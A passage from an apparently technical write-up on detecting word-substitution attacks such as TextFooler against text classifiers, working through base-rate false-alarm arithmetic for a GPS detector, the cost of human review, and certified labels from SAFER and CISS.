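πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The longer version of the GPS paper, Tuck and Verma's *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), gives enough detail to estimate f for a variant that ranks words by a slower method. Against TextFooler on AG's News, the variant's most sensitive setting caught 92.0% of altered texts, and 77.2% of the texts it flagged were altered. If half of the test texts were altered, this setting flagged about 27.2% of the unaltered ones. Under the same assumption, the other settings flagged 19% to 26%. The main version of GPS was more accurate on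 the same task, so its false-alarm rate was probably lower.

The table applies the rates of 92.0% and 27.2% to 100,000 texts. The last column shows the results for a detector that would catch as many altered texts but have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Share of texts altered | Altered texts flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | Flags that are correct | Flags that are correct with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
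| 50% | 46,000 | 13,600 | 77% | 99% |
| 10% | 9,200 | 24,480 | 27% | 91% |
| 1% | 920 | 26,928 | 3.3% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 27,173 | 0.3% | 8% |

If one text in 1,000 is altered, the detector flags about 300 texts for every altered one it finds. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Raising the threshold for a flag lowers this rate, but the detector then misses more altered texts.

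### Which texts to send to a person

Having a person check every flagged text would be expensive. At one minute each, the 27,265 flagged texts in the last row would take about 454 hours to check, and 92 of those texts would be altered. Human review makes more sense where altered texts are common or a wrong label does serious harm, as it may for reports of drug reactions. Elsewhere, a flag could trigger an automatic check first, such as a vote over altered copies.

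A human reviewer only needs to decide which label is correct, not whether someone altered the text. In the 2023 survey, people usually gave the correct label to reviews that TextFooler had altered, so human reviewers can correct many of the classifier's mistakes even when the changes are hard to spot.

A developer could also use certificates to choose texts for review, accepting certified labels and sending the rest to a person. SAFER's synonym lists work in both directions, so if an attacker used only listed synonyms, the original is one of the allowed versions of the altered text. If the altered text passes the certification test, the original would have received the same label, apart from the small statistical risk of error. CISS already leaves a label uncertified when the vote is too close.

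With SAFER and BERT on IMDB, this rule would flag at most 12.65% of ordinary reviews for checking, about half the false-alarm rate in the table. But each review would require 5,000 model calls, and an attacker could still use unlisted words.

An attacker who learns what triggers a referral could also submit thousands of harmless texts that trigger one, leaving reviewers less time for harmful ones. A service therefore needs a limit on referrals from each account and a rule for handling texts that nobody has time to check.
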